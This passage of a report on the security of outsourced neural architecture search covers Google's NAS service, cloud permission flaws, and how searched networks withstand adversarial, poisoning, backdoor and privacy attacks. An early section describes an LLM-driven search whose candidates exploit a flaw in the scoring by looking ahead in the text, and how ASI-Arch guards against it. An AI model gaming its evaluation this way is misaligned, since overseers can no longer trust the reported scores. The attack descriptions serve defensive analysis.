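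The customer also loses the fixed list of permitted parts. AgentNAS still has a list in its last phase, but a language model writes a new one for each task. Unlike a list of convolutions, code can also contain conditions. AgentNAS prompts the model to put some data augmentation (random changes to the training examples) inside the network's own code and to switch it on only during training. This is legitimate, so a customer can't treat all code that behaves differently in training and in use as a warning sign. LLMasTool avoids much of this problem because its modules come from public libraries, although the customer then depends on those libraries.

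The third risk is that the search finds a flaw in the scoring instead of a good network. This happened in 2026, when Woehrle and colleagues' search found networks that could look ahead in the text, though no language model had proposed them. Any search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep those that benefit from a mistake in the test, but a language model that can write arbitrary code has many more ways to come across such a mistake.

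ASI-Arch has several defences against this. Its software stops training runs with abnormally low loss, and it discards any network whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that information has leaked. Language models and automatic analysis check the code before training. For networks with 340 million weights, a stricter test changes the later words of a text and checks that the network's internal values for the earlier words stay the same.

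Part of the score is itself a judgement by a language model:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\big].$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet. The function $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no improvement, so an improvement in loss can add at most $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ to the fitness. The judge, a language model, scores qualities such as elegance and novelty from 1 to 10, and the program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Three extra points from the judge add $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{9} \approx 0.11$. A design can therefore rise in the ranking because the judge scores it highly, and the judge's influence grows late in the search, when the measured terms level off. Xu and colleagues did this deliberately to encourage variety.

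The 10% rule catches only large leaks. In one of the team's later comparisons, the best legitimate-looking candidate had a loss 6.4% below DeltaNet's. A network that matched that loss by reading ahead would pass the rule. Unless the code review caught the flaw, further designs could be based on that network before it reached the stricter test.

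## What must a customer trust when someone else runs the search?

A customer who pays for an architecture search may hand over all of the work or only part of it. In Google's commercial service, the customer writes most of the code, and Google runs the part that chooses candidate architectures. In other products, the customer uploads data and gets back a model. Who could cheat, and how, depends on how the work is divided.

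### How Google's service divides the work

Google Cloud calls its service "an experimentation tool" and warns customers not to expect a good result from just bringing their data. The customer picks a ready-made search space or defines one in a language that Google provides. The customer also supplies the trainer, a program that builds a candidate, trains it and measures it. The customer decides how accuracy, latency and other measurements combine into a reward. All of this goes into a container, which bundles a program with the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine.

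Google then starts many copies of the container on rented GPUs and gives each copy one suggested architecture. Each copy builds and trains the network, then reports the reward. Google's controller uses the rewards to choose its next suggestions. It learns by reinforcement unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to Google's API reference, *Vertex AI API . projects . locations . nasJobs*. There is no supernet, so each candidate has its own weights.

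In the first stage of the search, each candidate gets a short trial of an hour or two. In the second, the customer fully trains about ten of the best, since short trials can misrank candidates. Google Cloud's *Best practices and suggested workflow* estimates the cost by assuming that a short trial takes a thirtieth of the computation of full training. A search of 2,000 trials then takes as much computation as $2{,}000/30 \approx 67$ full trainings.

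Google Cloud estimates that a search costs a typical customer with its own search space about \$12,680. The 2,000 short trials cost \$7,400 and take 12.5 days with ten running at a time. Training the best ten costs \$2,400, and designing a short trial that predicts full training well costs the remaining \$2,880.

The hospital is not an ideal customer. Google Cloud advises against architecture search when data is limited or some classes are very rare, and pneumonia might be rare among the hospital's 40,000 X-rays. Google's only ready-made search space for medical images segments 3D images, and Google offers it only as a tutorial. Since the hospital lacks the in-house team that Google recommends, it would probably hire a contractor to write the search space and the trainer. The contractor would then have more influence over the result than Google.

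### What the customer can see of a search

For each trial, the service returns an identifier, a status, the start and end times, the number of training steps and the final measurements. A second record, described in Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, adds the parameters that define the trial's architecture and, if the candidate was fully trained, the result of that training. The customer can thus see what the controller tried and how each attempt scored. The customer can also retrain any listed architecture with the commands in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI client library*.

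The customer can't inspect the controller. Chef's *google_vertex_ai_nas_job resource*, a guide for people who audit cloud systems, lists the fields of a search job, and none of them holds the controller's internal state or random seed. Without these, the customer can't rerun the controller to confirm that it would make the same suggestions.

A dishonest controller can suggest only architectures from the customer's search space, and it doesn't measure them. But it could avoid a whole region of the space, and the customer would see nothing odd in the record, which would still list many plausible networks with slowly improving scores.

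A customer has two ways to test for this:

- The client software can generate a random architecture on the customer's own machine, without the controller. That gives the customer a random baseline that doesn't depend on Google. If the controller's best candidates don't beat it, the controller may be steering.
- The service also offers grid search, which goes through the combinations systematically instead of learning from rewards. In a small space, the customer could check that nothing is missing from the list. At \$3.70 per short trial, the average in Google's estimate, trying all 15,625 cells in NATS-Bench would cost about \$58,000. In a space of $10^{18}$ architectures it's out of the question.

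The measurements in the record, however, come from the trainer. If the hospital's contractor prefers one architecture, it could add a line of code that raises that architecture's reward by two percentage points. Where candidates are as evenly matched as in the DARTS space, that could be enough to put almost any of them first, and Google's service would record the inflated number unchanged.

One of Google's routine checks, meant to catch honest mistakes, might also expose a biased reward. Google Cloud's *Proxy task design* tells customers to take 10 to 20 models from the search space and confirm that the short trials rank them in the same order as full training does. Its example of a bad short trial has a correlation of −0.03, which is no better than chance. The check would catch a biased reward only if the favoured architecture was among the models and someone other than the contractor wrote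 the code that measured the fully trained networks.

### Which other products search architectures

Google's AutoML products are separate from this service and require much less from the customer. For images, the customer uploads labelled examples and receives a trained model with a summary of its performance. Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* says the validation images help to tune variables "that specify the model's structure", so the platform makes some choice of structure. The guide doesn't list the candidates, though, and the customer doesn't define a search space. Google trains, selects and evaluates the model, using 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing unless the customer divides the data.

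The version for tables of data is more open. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML* lets the customer inspect the architectures it evaluated, restrict the list or skip the search. Google uses "architecture" here to mean any set of model settings, and the candidates include boosted trees, which are not neural networks, though the customer can limit the candidates to neural networks. The pipeline trains a model for each candidate, keeps about ten of the best, retrains them on different portions of the data and combines them into one final model. An auditor of the final model would have about ten structures to read instead of one, unless the customer chose to compress them into a smaller model.

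According to the companies' 2024 documentation, Microsoft's Azure AutoML and Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot mostly choose among ready-made models. For tables, Azure tries standard algorithms with different settings. For images, it tunes well-known networks such as ResNet. Autopilot either blends several standard models or tunes one of a few types, including a simple neural network. Neither designs a new pattern of connections the way a cell search does. The delivered network is therefore less likely to contain a strange component, because its parts come from a short list of designs that thousands of people have examined.

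The boundary between tuning and architecture search is not strict. If a customer's training program treats the number of layers or the type of each operation as a setting, any tuning service can vary those settings and so perform a basic architecture search. Someone assessing a product should ask which properties of the network it can change, not whether it is marketed as AutoML or NAS.

Microsoft also released an open-source toolkit, Neural Network Intelligence (NNI), that searches for architectures. It includes methods such as DARTS and ENAS, as well as tools for tuning settings and shrinking models. Anyone can read its code and run it on their own machines, so a hospital can run the search itself without sending its X-rays elsewhere. But NNI's last stable release came out in September 2023, so a hospital that adopted it in 2026 would have to find and fix problems in three-year-old code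 itself.

| Product | What it searches | Who writes the list of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Google's NAS service | Architectures | The customer, or Google for ready-made spaces |
| Google AutoML, images | Some aspects of model structure | Google |
| Google AutoML, tables | Neural networks, boosted trees and their settings | Google, though the customer can narrow it |
| Azure AutoML | Mostly ready-made models and settings | Microsoft, though the customer can narrow it |
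| SageMaker Autopilot | Mostly ready-made models and settings | Amazon, though the customer can narrow it |
| NNI | Architectures, settings and smaller versions of models | The customer |

### What is still on sale

Google has closed much of its AutoML range. AutoML Text and AutoML Video ended in June and July 2025, and Google Cloud directs those customers to its Gemini models. The older versions of AutoML Vision and AutoML Tables closed in July 2024, after their features had moved to Vertex AI, Google's main machine-learning platform. Google's list of discontinued features does not include neural architecture search or the current AutoML for images and tables.

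Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) also suggest that architecture search and AutoML are still available. They announce no shutdown of either service between late June and early September, and Google Cloud had added no such notice by 21 October. The name has changed because Google Cloud is folding Vertex AI into a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. However, almost everything new in the notes concerns language models and agents, so Google seems to be maintaining architecture search rather than developing it. A hospital that plans to repeat its search in a few years should therefore keep its own copies of the code and results.

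### Who can see and change what

The table covers the parties from the first section, plus a separate row for each thing a supplier might provide. It assumes each party does only its own job, though in practice one company often does several.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What the customer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | The examples it contributes | Images and labels | Wrong labels, if an expert rechecks a sample |
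| Search space supplier | Usually nothing about the customer | Which operations and connections are available | An unfamiliar part, if someone reads the list |
| Code supplier | Whatever its code can reach while running, if the code can send it out | Training, scores and any files the job may write to | Scores that independent code can't reproduce, or unexpected network traffic |
| Operator | The search space, the candidates and their scores, and the data too if it controls the machines | Which candidates get a trial, and the results too if it controls the machines | Probably nothing, unless the customer repeats part of the search |
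| Host | The finished model, new inputs and outputs | Any answer, or the model itself | Changed answers to a fixed set of test images |
| Architecture supplier | Usually nothing after delivery | The structure of the network, before delivery | An odd component, if someone reads the code |

The last column rarely includes a test score, because most of the changes in the third column needn't lower accuracy. Someone who tampers with the data or the search space may want only a slightly worse network, or one with a particular weakness. Someone who builds a backdoor into the network's structure will make sure that it still classifies ordinary images correctly.

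The operator's row depends heavily on whether the operator also owns the machines. The controller in Google's service needs a description of the search space and a stream of rewards, not the X-rays. In principle, the hospital could train every candidate on its own computers and send only the scores to an outside controller. But if it rents both the controller and the computers from one company, the images are on machines that company controls. Google lets the customer supply the encryption key for whatever a search job creates, which protects stored files, but ordinary training still has to decrypt the images in the machine's memory. One answer is confidential computing, which aims to shield data while a program is using it.

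### The hospital's search, step by step

Suppose the hospital hires a contractor who uses Google's service. Google groups a customer's storage, programs and bills into projects, so the first decision is whose project to use. If the search runs in the contractor's project, the X-rays are kept in the contractor's storage, and the hospital sees only the results the contractor forwards. If the same search runs in the hospital's project, hospital staff can list all the trials themselves and keep the container, so the contractor can't hide inconvenient results from them.

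The search jobs also need permissions, which they get through a service account. Google Cloud's *Set up your environment* instructs the customer to give this account a role that can read, overwrite and delete stored files throughout the project. The contractor's trainer, and any library it loads, could therefore reach every file in the project, not only the training images. That would include any billing records the hospital keeps there. A simple precaution is to run the search in a new project that holds nothing else.

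The hospital should also decide which images to upload. Google recommends splitting the training data again for the first stage, with 90% for training and 10% for scoring. Each candidate in the short trials would then train on 27,000 of the hospital's images and be scored on the other 3,000. In the second stage, the ten finalists would train on all 30,000 and be compared on the 5,000 validation images. Scoring the two stages on different images helps to show whether the search has merely fitted one lucky split. The 5,000 test images aren't used in either stage and can stay at the hospital.

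The contractor then builds the container. Google Cloud's *How to use prebuilt search spaces and a prebuilt trainer* shows that the search space and the reward are both in the contractor's Python code. Changing either means editing that code and rebuilding the container. A reviewer who wants to know what the search can produce should start with that code, but also needs to know which version of the container ran. Google's command for testing a container locally uses the version labeled "latest", and that label moves whenever someone uploads a new version, so the contractor could show the reviewer one version and later run another. Recording the exact version prevents this, and signing it makes a later swap easier to detect.

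Some of the code comes from suppliers other than the contractor. Google's instructions have the customer download sample code from a public repository and install two extra libraries, and the trainer will normally also rely on PyTorch or TensorFlow. The contractor has probably read very little of this code. Google pins the two extra libraries to fixed versions, so neither bad updates nor security fixes are installed automatically.

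After about two weeks, the search has produced about 2,000 short trials and the contractor has trained ten finalists. The hospital lists the trials, checks that the chosen architecture is among them, and runs the finished network on its 5,000 test images with a program the contractor didn't write. The hospital then knows the network's accuracy. If the reviewer confirms that the delivered code matches the trial's parameters, the hospital also knows that the architecture came from the declared search space.

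The hospital must still trust that Google's controller didn't skip better candidates, that the contractor didn't skew the reward, and that the trainer didn't treat certain images differently when it set the weights. The last two concern the contractor, which the hospital may have chosen on price, so the contractor's references and willingness to hand over readable code deserve more attention than the name of the cloud company.

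The hospital could use AutoML for images instead of the contractor. Google would then supply the candidates, the training code and the search, and usually the hosting as well. Most hospitals would reasonably trust Google's engineers more than a small contractor's. But if that trust proved wrong, the hospital would have little to inspect, because it would have no training code to read and no search space of its own to compare with the result. It could still hold back its 5,000 test images and score the final model on them itself.

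### Flaws in cloud permissions

Most of the weaknesses that researchers have publicly reported in these platforms involve access permissions. These are ordinary cloud security problems and are not specific to machine learning.

The most relevant case is ModeLeak, a pair of weaknesses in Vertex AI that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published in November 2024. The first concerned custom jobs, which run any training code the customer provides. That code ran under a Google-managed account that could reach storage and database tables across the customer's project. To demonstrate the second, the researchers deployed a malicious model in a test environment and used it to copy out the other models there, including fine-tuned language models. Google fixed both problems.

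Unit 42 demonstrated the first weakness with ordinary training code, not an architecture search. But Google's reference describes each search trial as a custom job too, and a trial runs under the same kind of Google-managed account unless the customer names another. A search would therefore probably have been exposed in the same way. Google's current instructions have the customer create a separate account for searches, but the storage role they give it is still broad.

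Another weakness arises when a cloud service gives its storage areas, called buckets, predictable names. An attacker can register a name before the customer does, and the customer's files may then end up in the attacker's bucket. In August 2024, researchers at Aqua Security reported that several Amazon services, including SageMaker, were vulnerable to this, and Amazon changed them. For the same reason, Google tells customers in its setup instructions for architecture search to put a long random string in the bucket's name.

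On 20 July 2026, Google Cloud announced a fix for a more recent flaw, in web applications that its Agent Studio tool had generated before 1 July. The flaw let an attacker make an application's server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. Newly generated code accepts only approved Google addresses, so customers had to regenerate and redeploy their applications to get the fix. A hospital that had used only the search service would have had nothing to repair, but one that had built its radiologists' web page with Agent Studio might have.

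These attacks all have a definite fix, such as narrowing a permission, randomising a name or checking an address. Flaws in the search are harder to deal with because every component can be working as its designer intended. A controller that avoids part of the space still suggests valid architectures, and a trainer that adds two points to one candidate still computes the reward its author defined. Google can't correct that reward with a security update if the customer's own contractor wrote it.

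The two kinds of flaw can combine, though. An intruder who gets write access to a project's storage through a loose permission could alter the training images or replace the container, and the search would run normally but return a compromised result. Tight permissions therefore matter even to a customer who worries mainly about the search.

### Real attacks

There is no well-documented case of anyone attacking a real customer through an architecture search. The known attacks are experiments in which researchers played both attacker and victim.

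The lack of reported attacks on architecture searches is weak evidence that they are safe. Few organisations buy these searches, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack would also be hard to recognise, since a hospital with a slightly inferior network, or one with a trigger that nobody has used yet, has no reason to investigate. However, the main reason for the lack of reports may be that an attacker with access to a hospital's cloud project can usually steal the patient data directly, which is easier than manipulating a search and benefits the attacker sooner.

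Attackers have targeted the code that searches depend on. In late December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software index under the same name as a component of PyTorch. For about five days, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux could get the malicious package instead, and it collected files and system details from their machines. The PyTorch team removed the dependency and warned its users. A trainer built from that nightly version would have carried the package into every trial of a search, although the attack had nothing to do with architecture search.

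## Are searched networks easier to attack even when everyone is honest?

An architecture search can produce a vulnerable network even when everyone is honest, because it usually scores candidates on ordinary images without testing them against attacks. Pang and colleagues compared ten networks from NAS methods with seven hand-designed ones under five kinds of attack, and the searched networks did worse in most tests. The evidence is strongest for altered images and much weaker for membership inference, where a later study found the opposite. Pang and colleagues' explanation for the overall pattern also has serious gaps.

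### Altered images

Pang and colleagues presented their results at USENIX Security in August 2022. All ten searched networks consist of repeated cells, though one of them was picked at random rather than found by a real search. They used the CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 datasets and the 60-class subset of ImageNet.

To make adversarial examples, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that needs access to the network's weights. It changes the image in small steps towards an answer $c$ that the attacker has chosen:

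$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_t), c))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\ell$ is the loss, measured against the attacker's answer $c$. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, and $\Pi$ brings back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 brightness levels out of 255 and the limit on total change to 8, so a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, a change a person would hardly notice.

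The attacks used 1,000 test images from each dataset. The easy target was the class the network ranked second, and the hard target was the class it ranked last. On CIFAR10, attacks on searched networks succeeded more than 90% of the time with the easy target and more than 75% with the hard one. Attacks on hand-designed networks succeeded less often on all three datasets. The hospital's classifier has only two classes, so the wrong one is always the easy target.

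The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. With a limit of 4 levels and the hard target, attacks on more than 300 of the 1,000 images succeeded against seven searched networks, while attacks on fewer than ten images succeeded against seven hand-designed ones. The comparison is a little unfair because there were ten searched networks and only seven hand-designed ones, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. An attack that uses only the network's outputs, estimating the gradient from many slightly altered copies of the image, was also generally more effective against the searched networks.

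These tests used short attacks, with three steps for the easy target and seven for the hard one. This is a weakness because a network that resists a three-step attack can still fail after thirty steps. Pang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as they allowed larger changes to the image, because attacks on both groups approached 100% success.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, ran PGD for ten steps with the same limit of 8 levels and still found a large gap. Their attacker accepted any wrong answer. The figures are the accuracy that remained on CIFAR10:

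| Networks | Unaltered images | One large step | Ten small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hand-designed | 93.5% to 94.8% | 50.1% to 53.5% | 20.0% to 26.2% |
| Five searched | 96.9% to 97.9% | 51.7% to 66.1% | 3.2% to 11.1% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so neither group is safe, and replacing a searched network with a hand-designed one would not protect the hospital. The networks were also trained differently. ResNet-50 reached 94.4% on unaltered images here, while Pang and colleagues' ResNet reached 96.6%, so some of the gap in the last column may come from training rather than architecture.

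On larger images, neither group is consistently more robust. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks are more robust on ImageNet, where they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. After ten steps, the hand-designed DenseNet-169 kept 10.5% accuracy and DARTS 2.9%, but two other hand-designed networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, kept only 2.4% and 1.6%. A version of EfficientNet, which started from a search, was the most robust, with 17.0%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, VGG-16 did best with 27.6%, and DARTS came second with 19.3%.

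The ImageNet figures need some caution, because every network kept more accuracy under a normally stronger version of PGD than under plain PGD. Even so, knowing that a person designed a network is little help in predicting how it will do on a new dataset.

### Wrong labels, triggers and copies

In the poisoning test, Pang and colleagues gave random labels to up to 40% of the training images. With 20% of the CIFAR100 labels corrupted, the searched networks lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones, and the gap grew with the share of bad labels. Because the wrong labels were random, the test is also relevant to honest mistakes, such as a radiologist marking the wrong box.

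The backdoor attack, TrojanNN, designs the trigger and adjusts the network's weights together. The trigger was a partly transparent patch of 3 by 3 pixels. On CIFAR10, the attack worked nearly 100% of the time on most searched networks and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 3 points. Hand-designed networks were harder to compromise, especially when the attacker could build the trigger around only one internal neuron.

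Searched networks also seemed easier to copy by querying them. Pang and colleagues used 8,000 queries to copy each of four CIFAR10 networks and measured the mismatch with cross-entropy, which is lower for a better copy. When the copy was a DenseNet, cross-entropy was 1.05 for ENAS and 1.12 for DARTS, the two searched networks, compared with 1.25 for DenseNet and 1.51 for ResNet. When the copy was a ResNet, all four scores were between 1.26 and 1.29, so the difference nearly disappeared.

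However, cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of copying because it adds the uncertainty in the original's own answers to the mismatch between the two networks. An original that gives more confident answers can therefore get a lower score even if the copy is no closer to it.

### Guessing who was in the training data

For membership inference, the attacker saw only the predicted label. The attack alters an image until the label changes, estimates the size of the change, and uses that to guess whether the image was in the training set. Pang and colleagues scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

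On CIFAR100, the average AUC was close to 0.5 for hand-designed networks and more than 0.05 higher for searched ones. On the ImageNet subset, the hand-designed networks seemed to leak more. Pang and colleagues suggest that the hand-designed networks had overfitted this harder dataset. If so, membership inference depends at least partly on how much a network memorises, and a searched network that memorises less would be safer.

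*On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared ten searched and ten hand-designed architectures under five versions of a privacy attack, and found that the searched ones usually leaked less information. In one CIFAR10 test, where the attacker saw the network's confidence scores, nine of the ten searched networks leaked less than every hand-designed one.

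Huang and colleagues traced the disagreement to the code that Pang and colleagues had released, which tested the attack on images that the network classified with very high confidence. Huang and colleagues used samples that followed the distribution of the whole dataset. This is a good objection, since a hospital would want to know the risk to all its patients, not only those whose X-rays are easy to classify.

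The retest also has a weakness. Each network trained on only a quarter of the dataset, and five of the ten searched networks never fitted their CIFAR10 training images. ENAS, for example, classified about 66% of its training images correctly and 63% of the test images. A network that has memorised little of its training data can leak little about it, whether the network was searched or designed by hand. But the other five searched networks did fit their training images almost perfectly, and they still reached 76% to 81% accuracy on test images, compared with 54% to 78% for the hand-designed ones. On balance, the membership result of Pang and colleagues should not count as evidence against searched networks.

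Individual networks still need testing. Huang and colleagues took the most accurate 5% of a large collection of cells from the DARTS space, 2,678 in all, and ran their strongest attack on each. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88.

### Why learning fast might make a network easier to attack

Pang and colleagues propose a single cause for all five results. Most searches score candidates before they have finished training (DARTS takes only one trial step), so they favour architectures that learn fast. Two properties help a network learn fast, and according to Pang and colleagues, both also help an attacker.

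The first property is a smooth loss, which means that the gradient changes slowly as the weights $\theta$ change. Formally, there is a small constant $K$ such that

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le K\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for any two settings of the weights. If $K$ is small, the gradient at one point is still a good guide a few steps later.

The second is low gradient variance, which means that different training examples call for similar changes to the weights. With $g$ as the gradient from one randomly chosen batch, the variance is

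$$\text{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\big].$$

Suppose training on each of four X-rays would change one weight by 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The average change is 1 and the variance is 0.005. If the changes were instead 5, −3, 4 and −2, the average would still be 1 but the variance would be 12.5, and training on just one X-ray could move the weight in the wrong direction.

The argument then goes through the attacks:

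- PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so it benefits if that gradient is a reliable guide. An attacker who can only estimate the gradient benefits in the same way.
- A network that fits its training data easily also fits wrong labels easily.
- A backdoor attack combines a change to the input with a change to the training data, so it gains from both weaknesses.
- A network with a simple loss surface takes fewer queries to copy.
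- An attacker who sees only labels can follow a smooth decision boundary more easily and so estimate an image's distance from it.

Pang and colleagues also find that fast-learning cells tend to be wide and shallow, with an average of 2.8 connections on the longest path from input to output. These cells contain many skip connections, which DARTS tends to overuse.

### How well the explanation holds up

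The attack results and the shapes of the cells were measured, but the link between them is mostly a correlation. The evidence for smoothness is a set of plots of the loss around two searched and two hand-designed networks. Gradient variance was more than a hundred times lower in the searched networks before training, but it rose as they trained, and an attacker who alters images attacks the trained network. Pang and colleagues did not compare the vulnerability of networks produced by the same search with early and late scoring.

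They do offer a theorem that smoothness with respect to the weights carries over to smoothness with respect to the image. The proof fails because it treats a limit on how fast the gradient changes as a limit on how large the gradient is. A straight ramp has a constant slope, but it can be as steep as you like. A steep, straight loss is ideal for an attacker because the direction is reliable and every step does a lot of damage. If the loss is nearly flat, small changes to the image do little.

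AdvRush, a search for robust networks, makes the opposite assumption. According to *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), AdvRush favours candidates whose loss is smoother around the input image, on the grounds that this makes them harder to fool.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested both assumptions on all 6,466 distinct networks in NATS-Bench's cell space. It measured how strongly each network's outputs reacted to small changes in the image, and how sharply its loss curved near the image. Smoother networks, with lower values on these measures, tended to be more robust against one-step attacks and very small changes, as AdvRush assumes. The relationship faded when attacks could make larger changes.

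The CIFAR10 figures from Devaguptapu and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea that searched networks have smoother losses. If the loss were nearly linear, one large step would do almost as much damage as ten small steps that each correct the direction. ResNet-18's accuracy was 52.4% after the one-step attack and 24.3% after the ten-step attack, while DARTS's was 58.5% and 7.1%. The loss therefore seems to curve more around DARTS, the searched network, though differences in training might explain some of this.

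Skip connections alone don't convincingly explain why searched networks might be easier to attack. DenseNet uses them to connect all its layers, and it was among the most robust networks on CIFAR10.

Randomly picked architectures help to separate the effect of the search from that of the search space. Pang and colleagues report that nine of their networks had very similar vulnerability to backdoors and membership inference, but their random network did not share it, which suggests that the search contributed to it. Devaguptapu and colleagues trained random architectures from the DARTS space in four runs. These averaged 14.5% accuracy after ten steps of PGD, while the three searched networks from that space kept 7.1% to 9.8%.

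Devaguptapu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the search space is not the source of the weakness, because even the weakest hand-designed network in their comparison kept 20.0%. In their figures, the search seems to account for about half of the gap, and the rest could come from the space or the training. The random networks' results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

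Combining several small random networks raised accuracy under attack to 21.7%, with 93.8% on unaltered images. But a single hand-designed ResNet-18 got 24.3% and 93.5%, so there is little reason to use the combination.

### Changing the cells

If shallow cells and skip connections cause the weakness, changing them should help. Pang and colleagues made a version of DARTS with a deeper cell, one with 3x3 convolutions in place of the skip connections, and one with both changes:

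| CIFAR10 network | Easy target succeeds | Hard target succeeds | Backdoor trigger works | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

Both changes help, but an attack that succeeds two times in three is still a serious problem. The modified networks were also harder to copy, mainly because they were deeper.

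The networks became less resistant to wrong labels, particularly with the deeper cell. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cell is harder to fit to correctly labeled examples too. Both changes can also lengthen the search and lower accuracy. Replacing skip connections with convolutions adds weights, so the experiment can't show whether removing the skip connections or adding the weights helped.

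Other evidence supports depth more clearly than it supports avoiding skip connections. Jung and colleagues looked at 408 networks with exactly two 3x3 convolutions per cell, no 1x1 convolutions, and the same number of weights. Their average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the 20 most robust networks place the two convolutions one after the other. Adding a skip connection straight from the cell's input to its output did no apparent harm.

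### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the program attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. With seven steps of PGD for each batch, this takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

Pang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR10. Some searched networks, including DARTS, ended up about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed ones, but others, including DrNAS, did worse on both measures. A good result for one searched network doesn't mean another will respond as well.

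Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment across a whole search space in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. They adversarially trained the same 6,466 networks that Jung and colleagues had attacked after ordinary training. This took about 107,000 GPU-hours across three datasets and three random seeds.

After adversarial training, ranking the networks by ordinary accuracy on CIFAR10 gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy under PGD attack, with a rank correlation of 0.985. After ordinary training, the correlation between these two rankings was only 0.322. The PGD ranking after ordinary training also correlated weakly with the ranking after adversarial training (0.382), so attacking candidates that have had ordinary training is a poor way to choose an architecture for adversarial training.

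### Searching for robustness

An operator can also make robustness part of the score. Both of these studies ran local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to an architecture and keeps improvements. They ran it once with accuracy on unaltered images as the score and once with accuracy on attacked images:

| Candidates' training | Score used in the search | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Limit on pixel changes |
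|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered images | 94.7% | 41.2% | 1 level |
| Ordinary | Attacked images | 93.9% | 48.3% | 1 level |
| Adversarial | Unaltered images | 79.6% | 47.8% | 8 levels |
| Adversarial | Attacked images | 79.4% | 48.1% | 8 levels |

With ordinary training, searching for robustness raised accuracy under attack by 7 points and lowered it on unaltered images by less than one point, but the attacker could change each pixel by only one level. Adversarial training gave about the same accuracy against changes eight times as large. After adversarial training, the choice of score made almost no difference, and the best network in the space was only 0.1 points ahead. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 15 points lower than with ordinary training, though the two studies also trained their networks for different lengths of time. A hospital would have to think hard about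 accepting that loss if nobody is likely to tamper with its X-rays.

These results come from a small space of 6,466 networks, so a search designed for robustness might improve it more in a larger space. *HERCULES* (2026) describes several such searches. RobNet takes candidates from a supernet, gives each a few rounds of adversarial training, and measures its accuracy under attack. REASON uses a robustness score that does not depend on any particular attack. RNAS extends DARTS by comparing a network's outputs on normal and altered images, and WsrNAS looks for networks that are robust across a range of attack strengths. Devaguptapu and colleagues object to searches that include adversarial training because it's hard to tell how much of the final robustness comes from the architecture.

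*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) claims that searching for both accuracy and robustness can overcome the usual disadvantage of searched networks on harder tasks. Its search space is designed for adversarial training, and each search step is meant to reduce the loss on normal and attacked images together. The paper reports that the resulting architectures transferred well to other datasets, but the developers did this evaluation themselves.

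*NERO-Net* (2026), by contrast, leaves adversarial training out of the search. According to *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), it evolves convolutional networks using a score that combines accuracy before and after an attack. Leaving out adversarial training makes it easier to attribute any gain to the architecture. But the low correlation Wu and colleagues found is a reason to check whether the gain remains if the operator later adds adversarial training.

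### Transformers and unfamiliar images

Nearly all of this work concerns convolutional networks. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied 3,000 transformers for images, but they tested robustness to images that differ from the training data without any attacker, such as blurred photographs, sketches and pictures in unusual styles. They didn't compare searched transformers with hand-designed ones under attack.

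These results still matter for an honest search. Architectures whose ordinary accuracy differed by only 1.39 points on average differed by 3.80 points on average, and by up to 11.85, on the unfamiliar images. Nine training-free scores were poor at predicting which transformers would do well on these images, and counting a network's weights worked better. All 3,000 transformers inherited their weights from three supernets, so training each one separately might change some of the rankings.

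Most hospitals are more likely to replace a scanner than to receive a maliciously altered X-ray. If the cloud service picks a transformer only by its accuracy on images from the old scanner, it could easily pass over another that scores nearly the same on those images but would score several points higher on images from the new scanner.

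## Can someone spoil the search by tampering with its inputs?

Someone who wants a search to fail can tamper with its search space, its data or its scores. In published experiments, adding useless operations to the search space ruined the result so badly that any accuracy test would reveal the damage. Subtle changes to the images did almost nothing, and wrong labels did modest damage. The evidence on false scores is mostly indirect.

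### Adding useless operations
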